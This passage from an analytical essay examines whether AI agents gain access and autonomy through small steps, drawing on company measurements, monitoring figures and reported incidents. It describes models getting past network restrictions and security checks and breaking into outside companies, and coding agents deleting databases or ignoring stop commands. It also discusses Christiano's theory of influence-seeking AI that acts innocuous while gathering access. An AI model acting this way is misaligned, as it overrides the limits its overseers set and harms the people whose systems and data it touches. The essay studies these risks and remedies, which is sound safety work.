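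The island could require a named official to approve any change to the baseline and give reasons for it. This would keep the baseline from moving without a decision, but NASA's experience suggests it isn't enough. Lawrence Mulloy's launch waivers were formal decisions too, and reviewers still judged new damage against damage already accepted.

A request to raise the limit from 40 flights to 43 should therefore state the original ten, the date of that count, and every increase since. The minister may still have good reasons to approve it, but he will have to justify 33 more flights than the island started with, not just three.

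## How AI agents have been given more access and autonomy

An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this definition. While a chatbot can tell a programmer how to fix a fault in her website, an agent can open the files, make the change and put the new version online.

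The programmer controls the agent's access through permissions and its autonomy through approvals. She might let it edit the website but not open the customer database. Approvals determine how much it does before somebody checks. If she has to confirm every change, the agent has little autonomy, even if it has wide access. Turning on automatic approval and leaving it unattended gives it a lot of autonomy without giving it access to more files.

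She can move her own limit by changing a setting, without pressure from a challenger. Most published figures on how far people have moved such limits come from AI companies, and the most detailed come from Anthropic.

### Letting the agent run

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that this share rose gradually to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust".

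Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect which users remain at higher session counts. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Suppose heavy users choose automatic approval in 40 per cent of sessions from their first day, occasional users choose it in 15 per cent, and one newcomer in five is a heavy user. The average for newcomers is then 20 per cent. As the occasional users drop out, the average rises to 40 per cent, even though no one has changed their habits. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise comes from changes in their behaviour.

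Anthropic also measured how long turns last. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests may be because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to office work.

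The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new release, so Anthropic argues that better models alone did not cause the increase. It thinks that regular users were coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. From August to December 2025, interventions by its own staff also fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled.

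Anthropic concludes that the models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the length of a turn, because METR measures the time a person would need, not the time Claude actually runs. The conclusion also suits Anthropic as the company that sells the agent, because it implies that customers could safely delegate more.

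Even if every user kept the same settings, the total amount of work delegated to agents would grow as more people used them. In a later report on Claude Code, Anthropic looked at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and found that the share of projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

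### Approving less and interrupting more

People who use automatic approval may still be supervising the agent, but in a different way. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. If people had stopped watching, interruptions should have become rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

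The averages also fit a less reassuring explanation, that experienced users interrupt agents only when approving actions by hand. Suppose they interrupt 15 per cent of those turns and none of the turns with automatic approval. If 60 per cent of turns are approved by hand, the overall rate is still 9 per cent. Separate interruption rates for sessions with manual and automatic approval would show which explanation is right. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

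Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Claude exceeding its permissions is not among the common reasons, unless it falls under "doing too much". The interruptions therefore show that people are directing the work, but they are weaker evidence that people are enforcing limits on what Claude may do.

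Stepping in afterwards is also too late when an action can't be undone. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. About 0.8 per cent of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

In the same sample, a person was involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The true figures may be lower, because Claude classified the actions, and a manual check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

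Manual approval can also provide very little oversight. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 per cent of agents' requests. That rate could come from careful users, if about 7 per cent of the requests were unreasonable, or from users who hardly read the requests and refuse one now and then. A firm could tell which by slipping in some requests that users ought to refuse and counting how many they approve.

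Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. In 12 per cent of the cases where it stopped, it was asking for a missing password or other access. Such requests could easily expand an agent's access in small steps. A programmer who supplies a database password so that the agent can finish a job may not think to withdraw it afterwards. Anthropic's figures do not show how many people agreed to these requests or how long the access lasted.

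Outside researchers have also relied on data from Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with productivity data from GitHub and focuses on the longest turns. Such data can show how programmers work, but not what a bank or hospital lets its agents access.

### AI research inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also been delegating the development of its next models to Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of this work Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, explained in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At level 0 AI plays no part in a task, and at level 5 it works with no human involved. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most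 of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent by August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of it had reached level 5.

The underlying change may have been less sudden than it appears from these numbers. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only when it reaches level 4, just as the lake record in the climate experiment changed only when the lake failed to freeze. If a lot of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of it to level 4 by August. A February figure for level 3 would help show whether that happened.

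Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. A constant overestimate of Claude's contribution would not explain the rise from 1 to 26 per cent, but the rise could partly reflect staff writing more about what Claude did for them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The rise is probably too large for measurement error to explain all of it, but the exact figure is less certain than the direction.

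By August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before it happens. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. The low rate could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed actions it should have blocked.

A second program reads the transcripts afterwards and is meant to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in a thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. This system therefore sends a person about one transcript in every 1 to 2 million, though the staff who supervise particular tasks presumably see others.

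If reviewers have time for only about 50 transcripts, a case will have to be more serious to reach a person as the number of agents grows, even if nobody changes a rule. Reviewers would see the most serious one in 2,000 if 100,000 transcripts were flagged, and one in 4,000 if that number doubled. Anthropic has not described 50 as a fixed quota, so this is a risk to watch for rather than something that has happened.

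Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of that code has become the main constraint. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes instant, the project is only five times as fast. The obvious way to go faster is then to review less or have another AI system do the reviewing.

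### An outside check

Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. On 5 November METR published an investigation based on extensive private data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration.

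Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

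The investigation also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she said the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

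It is too early to call this threshold creep, which would require that a threshold was clearly crossed and no one responded. "Dramatic" has no clear cutoff, and careful people can disagree about whether a doubling qualifies. A company that would rather not respond can then decide that the threshold has not been reached, as a Western government might have decided that each Soviet move in Slantchev's Berlin story was not an invasion.

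### Access that nobody granted

In three cases disclosed in the summer of 2026, AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. The first involved an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods and released to a limited group of the company's staff. In one task, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public rules called for posting to GitHub. After about an hour, the model got past a restriction on outside access and posted its results to GitHub. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and told the user it had done so.

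OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says these problems were discovered because use was limited and monitored. The company withdrew the model from staff and quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen the submission, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

The two acts were clear violations, but the model reached them through many smaller actions. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. Its new monitor therefore follows the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. The monitor resembles the CUSUM rule at the radar post, which can raise an alarm even when every reading is within bounds.

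OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model, without good reason, explored other machines assigned to the same user and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

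That report appeared on 20 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company found on the same day that a group of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack had taken place from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI recognised its own part in it.

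On 26 August, METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The break-in at another company was an abrupt violation, but the messages may have been easier to overlook because each one could have seemed minor.

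OpenAI's response was much broader this time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it tightened its safeguards because of the attack and because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. It paused some training and later restored a more limited way for its systems to run code, checking each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the access that an account keeps whether or not a task needs it. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer systems.

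OpenAI had acted because Astra might reach a stated threshold, without waiting for proof. But its new restrictions soon failed. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network restriction, and that OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during security tests. The company disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, the Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, about three months or more before the disclosure. These breaches were also abrupt violations, and Anthropic's mistakes in setting up the tests helped to make them possible. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

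There is little evidence so far that Vaughan's "normalization of deviance", in which each safe outcome makes the next departure from a standard easier to accept, explains this record. Users who turn on automatic approval are not breaking a standard, because the product offers them that option. In the case Vaughan studied, NASA's managers kept flying the shuttle, whereas these companies withdrew access and added safeguards after the incidents.

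OpenAI's "low severity" category is a better place to look for the pattern Vaughan describes. Her account would fit if the company had once treated an attempt to enter a colleague's machine as a reason to stop, and later let such an attempt pass because earlier ones had done no harm. OpenAI has published only how it judged such acts after the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether its standard had changed.

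Where AI agents gained autonomy and kept it, people had chosen to extend it. Users turned on automatic approval, Anthropic assigned Claude more of its research, and OpenAI gave its long-running model back to staff after withdrawing it. Several of these changes were large and took only months. The systems also took some access without permission, in abrupt violations that led the companies to allow them less. Access that people grant one request at a time is the least documented, because nobody has published how much of it they later take back.

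## Whether an AI system could gain power through small steps

AI agents have most of their access and autonomy because people chose to give it to them, whereas the neighbour's captains moved closer to the island without asking permission. The theory of salami tactics therefore applies to AI only to the extent that its conditions still hold when one side asks and the other agrees.

### Requests and consent

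The definition in *Salami Tactics* requires a lasting rivalry, a lack of consent, a limited step and the prospect of another step. When a programmer gives an agent a database password so that it can finish a job, the last two conditions hold, because the password is a small concession and she will probably make others if the agent does the job well.

It is more doubtful that the programmer and the agent are rivals. Unlike the island, which gets nothing from a platform on its reef, the programmer gets a finished job, so she has a reason to say yes even if saying no would do her no harm. She and the agent are rivals only if it is pursuing something she doesn't want, and she can't tell from the request whether it is.

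Getting the password was not a fait accompli either, because she agreed to hand it over. An agent's requests are closer to Rákosi's rising demands in Hungary, but Rákosi could use a police force and a foreign army to back his demands, while an agent that asks for a password can rely only on being useful.

Someone who consents to each small increase in an AI system's power has not thereby consented to the total increase. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may read one system's output, write to another and approve a third party's access. A reviewer who checks each permission alone may find it harmless, even if the combination is dangerous.

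The person who consents may also lack the authority to consent. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports the worries of people who oversee AI in companies. One who works in healthcare described a colleague with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with someone who lacks that access. The second person can now reach the records through the agent. The colleague agreed to this, but the hospital that set the limit did not, and is presented with a fait accompli.

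### A system that seeks access

Researchers call an AI system *misaligned* if its aims differ from those its developers intended. If more access would help such a system pursue its aims, it might seek that access in small steps, for the same reason the neighbour's captains did.

Much of this argument goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He noted that developers train AI systems by searching through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeping the ones that score well. He argued that a system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because that is how a system gets influence. Developers therefore can't use the scores to tell it apart from a system that simply does what they want.

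Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers build capable systems by gradually modifying simpler ones, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear if developers took no special care.

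He expected them to gain influence at first by "making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They might earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. The islanders tolerate the platform on the reef because removing it would be worse for them than leaving it, but these steps would stay below the effective threshold because people like the results. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest would not prevent this, since seeming honest would then be the best way for an influence-seeker to get responsibility.

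An agent can also find out where the limit is at little risk, unlike a captain, who could lose his boat by testing the twelve-mile line. If a programmer refuses to give the agent a password, it can carry on with its work and ask another programmer next week.

Christiano expected the gradual process to end in a sudden breakdown. Eventually people would depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together. An influence-seeking system would then no longer have a reason to behave well. He thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest.

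The unauthorised access that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 came in abrupt violations rather than small steps. That is only weak evidence against Christiano's account, since a patient influence-seeker would leave much the same record as an honest agent. For the same reason, good behaviour can't count as evidence for his account, so the account is hard to test.

### Competition without a plan

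People could also lose influence to AI systems that have no aims of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these institutions need human work. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and give them a say. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could be in that position, even if it still held elections.

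Competition would push people to hand work over to AI agents and stop checking it. Suppose two competing firms use agents, and each earns 10 a year while both check everything their agents do. If one stops checking, it works faster and takes customers from the other, so it earns 12 and the other earns 6. If both stop, neither has an advantage, and the agents' mistakes reduce each firm's earnings to 8. Whatever the other does, each firm earns more by not checking, so both stop and end up earning less than when they both checked.

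In this case each firm relaxes its own limit, and nobody takes anything from it. If its managers judge their checks by what the competitor does now, instead of what they themselves did two years ago, their baseline shifts without a challenger moving it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

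Kulveit and colleagues argue that government intervention may only shift the problem from people's incomes to their influence over the government. If the state taxes AI profits and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

Christiano's essay contains an earlier version of this argument. He expected institutions to get better at whatever they can measure, so police forces, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. He thought there might be no point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues cite him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, which fits this part of the essay but not the part about influence-seekers.

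Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often met organised resistance. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and checks between institutions. But they show how resistance could fail, not that it usually would. AI companies withdrew access from their own systems in 2026, which shows that people can reverse at least some expansions of access.

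Another objection is that an AI system that faithfully served its owner would warn her where things were heading. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its owner is not enough, because every system could follow its instructions while competition led all the owners to an outcome they did not want. The two firms are in that kind of situation. Good advice might still help them out of it, such as a proposal for a contract under which both keep checking.

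The loss would also have to be permanent to count as the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover of control would not qualify. A firm that could hire new reviewers next year would be far from meeting this condition.

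### Harms that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is about harms that accumulate. Most writing on AI catastrophe describes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, a sudden event caused by a single extremely powerful system. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

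Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, cheap connected devices have given hackers a way into homes and power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

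Small harms add up like this only if they arrive faster than people repair them. Suppose a power grid fails once it has ten units of unrepaired damage. If it suffers two units a year and engineers can repair three, the damage never builds up. If AI-assisted attacks raise the yearly damage to four units, one is left over each year and the grid fails after ten years. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water, but the grid would fail even if its engineers never got used to the damage and complained about it every year.

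She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that it could do permanent damage, since most economies recovered.

This scenario doesn't require an AI system to gain power, so it serves mainly as a contrast. The table compares all three possibilities with Maass's conditions and adds a question that matters for the remedies.

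| | A system seeks access | Competition drives delegation | Harms build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rivalry | Yes, if its aims conflict with people's | Between firms or states | Not needed |
| No consent | In part, since people agree to the steps but don't know the aim | No, people choose to delegate | Often, since many victims never agreed |
| Limited steps | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Prospect of more | Yes | Yes, while delegation pays | Yes |
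| Someone to deter | Possibly the system | Firms and governments | Those who cause some of the harms |

Only the system that seeks access comes close to meeting all four conditions, and it is also the case with the least direct evidence.

### Whether one grant leads to the next

Fearon's slope measures how much one gain helps the challenger win the next. For AI, the similar question is whether each grant of access makes it harder to refuse the next request or to take back what the system already has.

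Some access leads directly to more. According to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, an agent may be unable to open sensitive files itself but still have the authority to approve someone else's access to them. That authority can easily lead to further access, while permission to read only last year's sales figures leads to almost none.

People may also lose the skills they would need to work without the agent. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a model in which a person's skill grows with practice and fades without it. The person delegates more tasks when the AI does better than they do alone, and fewer when it does worse.

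Suppose her skill and the AI's are both 0.5. At Huang and Vishnoi's default rate of forgetting, the outcome depends on whether she starts by delegating more or less than a third of her tasks. If she starts at 30 per cent, she gets enough practice to overtake the AI, delegates less and less, and ends up doing everything herself at full skill. If she starts at 40 per cent, she falls behind the AI, delegates more, and eventually has no skill left.

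A better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If its skill and hers are both 0.8, the dividing line falls to 11 per cent. Delegation can improve her results at first even when it worsens them in the long run, so early success doesn't show which outcome she is heading towards. Huang and Vishnoi found the same pattern in several variations of the model. They intend the model to show what kind of behaviour to expect, not how fast a real person's skill would fade.

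*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a society that delegated a skill for ten years might need centuries of practice to recover it. The paper warns that existing evidence supports the model's rates of skill decay, but not the tipping points it predicts. The same caution applies to Huang and Vishnoi's dividing line.

It may be harder still for one person to stop delegating after everyone else has started. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the benefit to each user as

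*U* = *P*/*C* + *rn*

where *P* is the chance that the work comes out right, *C* the effort it takes, *n* the number of people who delegate, and *r* what each user gains for every person who works the same way. *P* falls as *n* rises, because people check less and become worse at checking.

Suppose *C* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.01. With 10 users and a 90 per cent chance of success, each user gets 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9. With 100 users and a 60 per cent chance, each gets 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. Users are better off by their own reckoning, although their work now goes wrong four times as often. If only one user went back to the old way, that user would lose the benefit of working like everyone else.

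Christiano described an extreme case in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose such a reversal. In that world, small gains in power would very easily lead to larger ones, but AI agents in 2026 are far from that position.

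### From reading code to running it

An AI system's access can become harder to reverse over time. Suppose that in January a software firm lets an agent read its code and answer engineers' questions. The firm can withdraw this permission in a few minutes, but it can't take back what the agent has already read. If the code contains passwords, somebody has to spend an afternoon replacing them.

Copies of the code may survive elsewhere too. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents, including chatbots. In one, Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from GitHub projects after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Data from more than 20,000 projects, including keys and access tokens, remained available this way.

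In March the firm lets the agent change the code, and the agent makes 40 changes a week. By September it has made 1,040. The firm can still withdraw the permission in minutes, but its engineers have built on the agent's changes, so restoring the March version of the code would erase their work too. If the firm stops trusting the agent and has an engineer check every change, at 15 minutes each, the review will take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

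By then some mistakes may have reached customers. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

The agent's changes also give the firm a reason to grant the next permission. Two engineers release new versions by hand and can handle 20 changes a week, so half of the agent's work piles up. In January, the firm would have lost nothing by refusing to let the agent release code. By September, refusing means that 20 finished changes a week go unused.

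In October the firm lets the agent run deployment, the process that puts new code into service. For the first few weeks, the two engineers can take over again within a day. A year later one of them has left and the other is out of practice. The firm would now need perhaps two months to hire and train a replacement, and would release very little in the meantime.

At this stage the agent can also do irreversible damage. At PocketOS, a coding agent was working on a routine task in a test system. It used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live systems. In about nine seconds it deleted the company's main database and every backup stored with it.

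An agent can reach this stage without anyone deciding that it should. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues relied on public incident databases and press reports for these cases, so some details may be missing or wrong.

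The firm can prepare in advance to make reversal easier. Wang and colleagues point out that people can undo an agent's action only if the action leaves intact whatever they need to reverse it. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup that the agent's token could not access, the company could have restored most of its data.

### Reasons for doubt

The example assumes that the firm keeps granting access, but it could stop at any stage. It can revoke a permission in minutes and check logs to see what the agent did. A response is easy and likely to work, so two of the main conditions that Maass says favour salami tactics are missing.

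This is a good reason to think most expansions will stay reversible, provided somebody reviews them. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which authority that people had delegated for one purpose spread to others, 28 of them at the higher of their two levels of autonomy. The databases contain only failures that became public, so these counts can't show how often this happens. In 42 other incidents, people saw the problem but failed to regain control. In one of them, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her email while it ignored the stop commands from her phone. It had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

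Developers also replace their models often, which would interrupt any long campaign. A model that spent six months gaining a firm's trust might be replaced by a successor with different aims. But firms usually grant access to an account or a role rather than to a particular model, so the successor may inherit it. Replacement is therefore a better defence against one system's plan than against the gradual growth of access. It may not even stop the plan if similar training gives the successor similar aims.

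A campaign would have to escape the notice of many people, including users, employers, developers and outside evaluators. But each of them may see only one part of it, and every part may look reasonable. Christiano adds that watchers need to understand the situation better than the system they are watching does. If people automate the watching because they can't keep up, they have to trust the monitor too. A simple record of every permission would still help, as long as the agent can't alter it, because people can read it without understanding the situation better than the agent does.

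Some people doubt that a dangerous AI system would ever seek power through small steps, because a system strong enough to take power outright would not need them and a weaker one would risk exposure with each step. If every step carried a 2 per cent chance of exposure, people would have a 64 per cent chance of catching it within 50 steps.

That calculation applies to steps that break a rule. If the agent asks openly and people agree, there may be nothing to expose until the end. A system's strength can also grow, so one that is too weak to win today may be strong enough after another year of grants. The argument does show that patience is risky for a system that expects its developers to replace it soon. Such a system might act early and fail, which would warn everyone else. Christiano worried that people would fix small failures so promptly that they never got a warning large enough to make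 them act. The break-in at Hugging Face was a fairly large warning, and companies did respond.

Finally, growing access may not be a problem at all, since people normally give more responsibility to those who do good work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. This suggests they were responding to evidence rather than approving requests out of habit.

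Good performance is a sound reason to let an agent do more of the same work, but a weaker one to let it do something riskier. Suppose the firm's agent has completed 200 changes without an error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). At 40 changes a week, that would be more than one error every two weeks. The firm can accept this if people check each change before release, but perhaps not if a single change could delete the customer database. If the agent is an influence-seeker, the record is even less informative, because the agent would do good work until it no longer had to.

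### Which remedies carry over

The firm can review an agent's total access against a fixed date without knowing whether it has an opponent. In October, it can list everything the agent could do in January and everything it can do now, and ask whether it would grant all the added access at once. This would catch an influence-seeker's requests as well as a manager's shortcuts. The list should include what the agent can do by combining permissions and what it can get other agents to do.

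The firm can also let access expire. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving an agent sensitive access only for as long as a task lasts. An agent that passes part of the task to another agent should pass on only the permissions that part requires. The programmer's database password would then stop working when the job ended, and somebody would have to decide to renew it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority whenever the evidence of its safety weakens. Better evidence could restore or extend that authority, but only up to a ceiling declared by the agent's owner. Without a ceiling, an agent could keep gaining access for as long as its record stayed good.

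People can stop relying on an AI system more easily if they keep practicing the work it does. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI, and cites the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots should fly by hand more often. At the software firm, the engineers could release the code themselves for one week a month. This would slow the firm down a little, but the engineers could still take over if they had to.

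A technical barrier, like the garrison in West Berlin, can leave an agent no way forward except an open breach. Wang and colleagues note that an instruction in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. But if the agent's account lacks permission to delete the database, the agent would have to break into another account to do so. People are much more likely to notice a break-in than one more routine deletion.

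Threats of punishment are less likely to carry over to AI systems, because they work only on a party that takes them into account. Nothing in the account of the Amazon agent suggests that a threat would have changed what it did with the access it inherited. An influence-seeker might respond to the threat of a shutdown, since a shutdown would end its influence, but the threat would also give it a reason to hide. For example, if a firm shut down every agent that asked for too much, the remaining agents could be those that had learned not to ask.

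When competition drives firms and governments to delegate to AI agents, ordinary penalties can deter them. Suppose two competing firms each earn 10 a year when both check their agents, and a law fines a firm 3 a year for not checking. If one firm checks, the other earns 10 by checking and 9, after the fine, by stopping. If one firm stops, the other earns 6 by checking and 5 by stopping. Both therefore keep checking. But if better agents raise the earnings of a firm that stops alone from 12 to 15 before the fine, it would earn 12 after the fine, so it will stop.

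Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen to most limits on AI. The more value people give up by following a rule, the stronger their reason to evade it, and countries without the rule gain an advantage over those that have it. They think such limits will mostly serve as "stopgaps" and will depend on international coordination.

Accumulating harms need a different kind of monitoring because no single agency sees all of them. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each track one sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI development. These bodies would need a common measure of harm, so that harms could be added up across sectors, and a threshold for raising the alarm. She leaves the choice of threshold to later work.
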